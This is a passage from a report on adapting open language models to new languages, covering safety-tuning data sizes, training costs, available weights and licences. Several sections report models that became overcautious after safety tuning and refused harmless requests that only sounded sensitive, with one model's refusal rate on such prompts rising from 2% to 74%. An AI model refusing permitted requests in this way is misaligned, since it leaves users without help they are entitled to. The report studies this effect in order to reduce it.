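| 0 | 2.37 | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
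| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 250 examples, and doubling the number from 500 to 1,000 added little. Choosing the examples well helped most when there were few of them. With larger sets, the models also refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so if more refusal examples are added, the increase in false refusals eventually outweighs the gain in safety.

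In *AnswerCarefully*, Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) had people write 1,800 sensitive questions in Japanese with careful reference answers. They tuned a 13B Japanese base model on about 132,000 general examples plus either 762 or 1,464 of the safety examples, then tested it on the 336 questions they had held back.

| Safety data added | Unsafe answers | Safe and useful answers |
|---|---|---|
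| None | 44.5% | 43.6% |
| 762 examples | 35.7% | 53.8% |
| 1,464 examples | 27.4% | 59.5% |
| 762 examples, repeated 16 times | 21.8% | 63.0% |
| 1,464 examples, repeated 16 times | 15.3% | 71.9% |

Dilution probably explains part of the difference from the English results. A thousand safety examples made up nearly 5% of the training data in Pham and colleagues' experiment, while the 1,464 here were only about 1%. Repeating them 16 times raised their share to about 15% and roughly halved the unsafe rate. The number of different examples also mattered, since the larger set did better at both levels of repetition. GaMS3's 459 safety examples were only about half a percent of the final tuning stage, so repeating them might have helped.

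The Japanese test is also harder to pass by refusing, because its questions mostly call for a careful answer and the graders' scale separates a useful answer from a safe but useless one. None of the safety sets lowered scores on general questions. But the team hadn't yet built a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, so it couldn't measure the kind of false refusal that safety tuning most often causes. The project's members wrote in an earlier account, *LLM-jp* (2024), that making their models safe clearly needed more data and effort.

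The reference answers also made automatic grading more reliable. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings when it graded with the reference answer, up from 0.51 without it. The higher figure is about the same as the agreement among the human raters. A small team that pays native speakers to write safe answers can therefore set some aside for grading.

### What the wording of a refusal teaches

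Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used even less data. They tuned base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples, then compared them with the developers' own chat models. They also varied the safe answers, which gave an apology and then a reason, only a reason, or a reason that named what the user had asked for, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal".

| Model | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
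|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base, apology and reason | 2% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, reason only | 2% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, reason naming the request | 4% | 80% |
| Meta's chat model | 7% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B base, apology and reason | 1% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B base, reason only | 4% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B base, reason naming the request | 6% | 83% |
| Mistral's chat model | 69% | 96% |

Tuning on 256 examples was enough to match or beat the makers' own safety tuning on openly harmful requests. But when the tuning data included apologies, the tuned Llama model refused most harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. The grading was strict, counting any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, but Meta's chat model passed the same test far more often.

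Adding more safety examples of the same kind didn't help. When Kim and Kim raised the number from 256 to 2,048, the share of harmless requests that the Llama model answered fell from 39% to 35% with training on apologies and reasons, and from 48% to 16% with apologies alone. With reasons alone, it stayed at about 70%. Kim and Kim conclude that a stock apology leads a model to react to alarming words instead of the user's intent. Zhang and colleagues found that fixed refusals can be easy to overwrite, which is another reason for a local team to write varied, specific answers.

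### Broad safety or a few familiar refusals

A few thousand safety examples can't cover every harmful request, but there is good evidence that models generalise from them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-8B was trained only on refusals of harmful political requests, its unsafe rate in other areas fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. The safety examples in Pham and colleagues' study were plain requests, yet they protected the model against many disguised ones. In Lim and colleagues' study, toxic answers on the English ToxiGen test fell from 19.5% to 5.9% after training on Singlish forum posts.

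But the protection is uneven. Kim and Kim's Llama model answered only 2% of the blunt requests, but its average unsafe rate was 21% on four broader tests that included attempts to get around its refusals. For Mistral, the figures were 1% and 16%. These results are closer to Pham and colleagues' than they first appear, since Pham and colleagues' Llama 2 model had an unsafe rate of 14.4% under attack with 250 safety examples. Larger sets might have narrowed the gap. But Nakamura and colleagues thought that Aurora-M, even with 5,000 examples, needed more training on cyberattacks, privacy, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

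In the political experiment, the model became safer in other areas, but its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%. It had evidently learned to decline anything that sounded sensitive. A few thousand examples, and sometimes a few hundred, seem to teach a model to refuse requests well beyond the topics in the data. Judgement about when to refuse generalises much less, so a local team has to teach it separately, with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones and answers that address the particular request.

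Some harms need their own training data because refusal is the wrong response to them. The retrained Sailor2 still gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of the misinformation prompts, where the model needed to know the facts or send the user to a doctor. Zamir and colleagues recommend collecting separate examples for harmful requests, bias and toxicity, with some written by the communities that speak the language. They also propose separate guard models, which they think could be easier to control than tuning alone.

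### What a chat model's head start is worth

Pham and colleagues ran part of their experiment on both the base and chat versions of Llama 3. They trained both on the same kind of general instructions and the same small numbers of randomly chosen safety examples, so comparing the two gives a rough measure of how much local safety tuning the developer's alignment saves.

| Harm score (0–4) | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 chat |
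|---|---|---|
| 50 safety examples | 2.09 | 1.28 |
| 100 safety examples | 1.80 | 0.83 |

The chat model was safer with 50 examples than the base model was with 100. In the main experiment, the Llama 2 model needed between 250 and 350 random examples to reach a score of 0.83, so the head start was equivalent to roughly 200 examples. That matters to a team with almost no safety data, but is a small advantage for a team that can write or translate a thousand examples. This is consistent with Neuwinger and colleagues' result with Apertus, where unsafe rates from the two starting points were almost the same after training on a very large safety dataset.

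Neither model in this comparison was taught a new language. A chat model trained on hundreds of millions of words of raw text may have lost some of its advantage, and starting from it would then save fewer than 200 examples. The maker's tuning also helps a model avoid refusing harmless requests, a benefit that harm scores don't measure and that is harder to replace. Meta's chat model answered 85% of the harmless XSTest requests, more than any Llama model that Kim and Kim tuned themselves.

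The safety advantage of starting from a chat model also depends on who made the model. Mistral's chat model answered 69% of the blunt harmful requests in Kim and Kim's test, while the Mistral base model answered between 1% and 6% after tuning on 256 safety examples. A team that chose Mistral's chat model for its safety would have gained very little, and could have learned this in an afternoon by testing the model in English before any language training.

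## What each order costs and which weights it needs

In the Basque experiments, Sainz and colleagues used most of their computing to teach the language, and that stage took the same amount whether they started from a base model or a chat model. They reported one figure in GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour) for each data mixture, covering both starting points.

| Data used to train Llama 3.1 8B | A100 GPU hours |
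|---|---|
| English instructions only | 192 |
| Basque instructions only | 265 |
| Basque text only | 1,730 |
| Basque text and English instructions | 1,933 |
| Basque text and instructions in both languages | 2,328 |

Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. Neither number depends on whether training starts from a chat model or a base model. The 70B model took 16,005 hours, about eight times as long as the 8B model on a similar mixture, roughly the ratio of their sizes.

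Sainz and colleagues trained their 8B model on a total of 14 billion tokens of Basque over four passes, using about 124 GPU hours per billion tokens. Sarasua and colleagues trained on a single machine with eight A100s. Their 8B models took 512 GPU hours for Basque, 534 for Welsh and 556 for Swahili, or about three days each. The Basque run covered 7.2 billion tokens, so it used 71 GPU hours per billion. Sainz and colleagues spread each 8B run over 128 GPUs, and some of the difference is probably time the chips spent exchanging data.

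The same number of words can take much more compute to process in another language. Llama's tokenizer splits an average Basque word into nearly three tokens, and it breaks text in some other scripts into even smaller pieces. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that, without added vocabulary, Qwen2.5 needs 3.48 times as many steps to process Amharic text.

### What a base-first team has to add

A base-first team must also do the general chat training that a chat-first team gets from the model's maker. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026), in *Typhoon-S*, did this for Thai with little compute. They started from ThaiLLM-8B, a Qwen3 base model that a Thai project had trained on 64 billion tokens of Thai text. They tuned it on 340,000 examples, 40,000 in Thai and the rest from open English datasets. They then used 160,000 of the examples for distillation from a larger chat model, a method similar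 to the one AI Singapore used for SEA-LION v4.8. The whole process took about two days on eight H100s, which are faster than A100s.

The team avoided most of the cost of writing Thai data by using translated prompts from real English-speaking users and prompts from existing Thai datasets, and having a much larger Qwen model write the answers. When the team left these examples out while fine-tuning a general Qwen3 base model, accuracy on Thai instructions fell from 73% to 57%.

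The finished model averaged 71.2 on a set of Thai tasks, compared with 66.7 for Alibaba's own Qwen3 8B chat model. On the full set of English and Thai tests, it averaged 50.0 to the chat model's 54.0, with large gaps in maths, science and coding. A team that starts from a chat model already has those abilities and only has to avoid losing them. The tests didn't cover refusals, so they don't show how safe an assistant can be made with two days of tuning.

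Human evaluation can use more computing than training. Sainz and colleagues ran eighteen 8B models and one 70B model on eleven A100s for their vote among Basque speakers. If those chips ran throughout the 14-day event, they used about 3,700 GPU hours, nearly twice as many as it took to train the chat-first 8B model in the safety test. The team also offered prizes for participation, and had to find and ban people who voted carelessly to win them. It collected and released 12,890 preferences, which a later team could use for preference tuning in Basque.

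Published figures for a single run also leave out the experiments that led to it. Sainz and colleagues used 39,879 GPU hours to train 19 models, about 21 times as many as one 8B run took. A team that copies a published recipe avoids most of those experiments, but it should still expect to repeat a run or two.

### What the cheaper designs save

Training only the outer layers, as ElChat does, or only low-rank adapters saves much more memory than computation. Each weight normally requires three calculations of similar size per token: making the prediction, passing the error back through the network, and working out the weight's own update. Freezing a weight removes only the last, so it saves at most about a third of the computation.

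The memory saving is much larger. Ordinary full training needs about 16 bytes per weight for the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages, while a frozen weight needs only two. Full training of an 8B model therefore needs about 128 GB, more than one 80 GB A100 has. ElChat fits on a single GPU because frozen weights need less memory. At the rates above, even full training on its 500 million tokens would take 36 to 62 A100 hours.

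Memory also limits the size of model a small team can adapt. By the same rule, a 70B model needs about 1.1 terabytes for full training, but eight A100s have 640 GB between them. Even if the team moved some of the data off the GPUs, the Basque 70B run would take at least 83 days on eight chips, so adapters are more realistic at that size.

Some model makers now prepare base models for adapters. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the conversation-turn markers in its Qwen3.5 9B base model, so developers can tune the model on chats without retraining the embedding matrix. That matrix stores 4,096 numbers for each of 248,320 tokens, or about a billion numbers in total.

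Adding the chat vector costs even less, because an ordinary computer can do it one matrix at a time. The team still has to pay for the language stage.

### A budget for eight GPUs

The following budget is for a university group with an 8B model, eight 80 GB A100s and about 500 million words of text. The training times come from the experiments above, and the staff times and prices are assumptions.

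- Every route starts with full training on 7.2 billion tokens, a fifth of them English. This takes 550 GPU hours, as in the runs by Sarasua and colleagues.
- The chat-first team mixes in 200,000 English instructions sampled from the chat model. Four passes at the length and cost of the Basque study's instructions take about 40 GPU hours.
- The base-first team repeats the Thai recipe, which took 384 H100 hours. Sainz and colleagues spent 960 H100 hours on a Basque base model and 1,730 A100 hours on a comparable run, so this is equivalent to about 690 A100 hours.
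- The base-first team uses 2,000 safety examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones. The other teams use 1,800, because in the Llama 3 comparison by Pham and colleagues the chat model's head start was worth roughly 200 examples.
- A native speaker corrects each machine-drafted safety example in five minutes. The base-first team also checks 2,000 of its general instructions, at two minutes each.
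- Two people grade answers to 200 prompts in both languages, at a minute per answer, before and after safety tuning.
- A GPU hour costs 2 dollars and an hour of staff time costs 20.

| | Chat-first | Base-first | Chat vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language training (GPU hours) | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| General chat training (GPU hours) | 40 | 690 | 0 |
| Safety tuning (GPU hours) | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
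| Training time on eight GPUs (days) | 3.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Correcting safety examples (staff hours) | 150 | 167 | 150 |
| Checking instructions (staff hours) | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| Grading answers (staff hours) | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Total cost (dollars) | 4,700 | 7,700 | 4,600 |

Starting from a base model costs about $3,000 more than starting from a chat model. Only about $330 of that pays for extra safety examples, and the rest pays for general chat training and checking its data. On these assumptions, the savings on safety are little reason to start from the chat model, but the other savings are a good one.

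Staff time costs more than computing in all three routes, so the total depends heavily on how the team gets its safety data. If native speakers took 20 minutes to write each example from scratch, every route would cost at least 9,000 dollars more. Language training at the slower rate of Sainz and colleagues would take about 890 GPU hours instead of 550, but add less than 700 dollars.

The base-first team could also reduce its computing by skipping distillation. Sainz and colleagues used 192 A100 hours to tune on a million sampled English instructions, compared with the 690 hours in the budget. But Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai found that fine-tuning alone produced a weaker assistant, which scored 37.5 on average, compared with 43.9 after distillation.

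A team may also find a model that somebody has already trained on the language, as Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai did with ThaiLLM. At the rates above, training an 8B model on ThaiLLM's 64 billion tokens would take between 4,500 and 7,900 A100 hours, or 24 to 41 days on eight GPUs. No chat-first team could do that much Thai training on this budget. A team that starts from such a model can tune it locally or, if the makers' weights are available, add the chat vector with very little compute.

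New models arrive often enough that the team should plan to repeat the work. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B in August. For each new model, the team has to repeat the language stage, which takes about three days at 8B, but it can reuse its safety examples, instructions and test prompts. The staff time spent on them is therefore more valuable in the long term than it would appear from the budget for a single model.

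### Which weights each route needs

The chat-first order needs the maker's chat model, the base-first order needs the base model, and the chat vector needs both. The Thai recipe also needs a larger chat model with the same vocabulary as the model it teaches, because the recipe compares the two models' probabilities token by token.

Some makers don't publish their base models. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that Microsoft withheld the base versions of Phi-3 and Phi-4 for safety reasons, and that EXAONE 3.5, Velvet and Trillion were also available only as chat models. A team adapting one of these models can't add a chat vector, but it could still use ElChat.

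Other model families offer both base and chat versions, at least in the sizes a small team can train. Qwen released Qwen3.5 in eight sizes in February and March 2026, from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, and also publishes base versions of the 2B, 4B and 9B models. Ahmed's Hassaniya project used both versions of Google's Gemma 4 E4B, and Neuwinger and colleagues used both versions of Apertus 8B.

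A model labelled "base" may have had some chat training. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as "pre-trained only", but the same page lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". A developer asked the company which description was right in a public question, *Clarification on whether Qwen3.5-9B-Base received any post-training*. The second description may be left over from the chat model's page. But Qwen did train the conversation markers, so the base model has probably seen some text in chat format. It may already refuse some harmful requests, so a base-first team should test the downloaded model on them before training.

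Published weights can also be too large to use. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has more than a trillion parameters and is a download of over 600 GB. Loading the weights would nearly fill the memory of eight A100s before training began.

### What the licences allow

Qwen released its Qwen3.5 4B base model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Developers can modify, sell and redistribute the model, and put their own terms on the modified version, provided they include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed.

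Apache 2.0 doesn't in itself forbid releasing a tuned model under a more restrictive licence, but users sometimes misunderstand this. In *License Violation Alert*, a user complained to Qwen that another developer had illegally released a model tuned from the 2B base version under the more restrictive Business Source License. Whether the complaint was valid would depend on whether the developer had met Apache 2.0's other conditions. A regional team can avoid such disputes by naming the original model and including its licence with the release.

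Licence terms can vary within one model family, so a team should check the licence of the exact model it plans to download. Qwen3.8-27B has the Apache licence, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the weights of the larger Qwen3.8-Max come with a custom licence.

Other developers' licence terms differ too. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that Z.ai, another Chinese company, used the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot's modified version for Kimi K2 did not meet the open-source definition. Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively* reports that Moonshot used a modified MIT licence again for Kimi K3 in July 2026. That list excludes models under Meta's Llama licence because the licence restricts their use.

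Meta's licence terms affect most of the models in the experiments on training order. The Llama 3.1 licence allows modified versions, but developers who distribute one must display "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama". The naming rule also covers other models trained on Llama 3.1's outputs. A team that starts from an Apache-licensed base model could therefore still be bound by Meta's conditions if it trains on instructions generated by Llama.

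Instruction datasets have their own licences, which affect base-first teams most because they need the most data. The English dataset that Sarasua and colleagues translated for their two instruction-tuned Basque models carries a Llama licence and a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A university could train on it for research, but a company that wanted to sell the resulting assistant would need other data. The study's chat-vector model didn't use this dataset, so the restriction doesn't apply to it.
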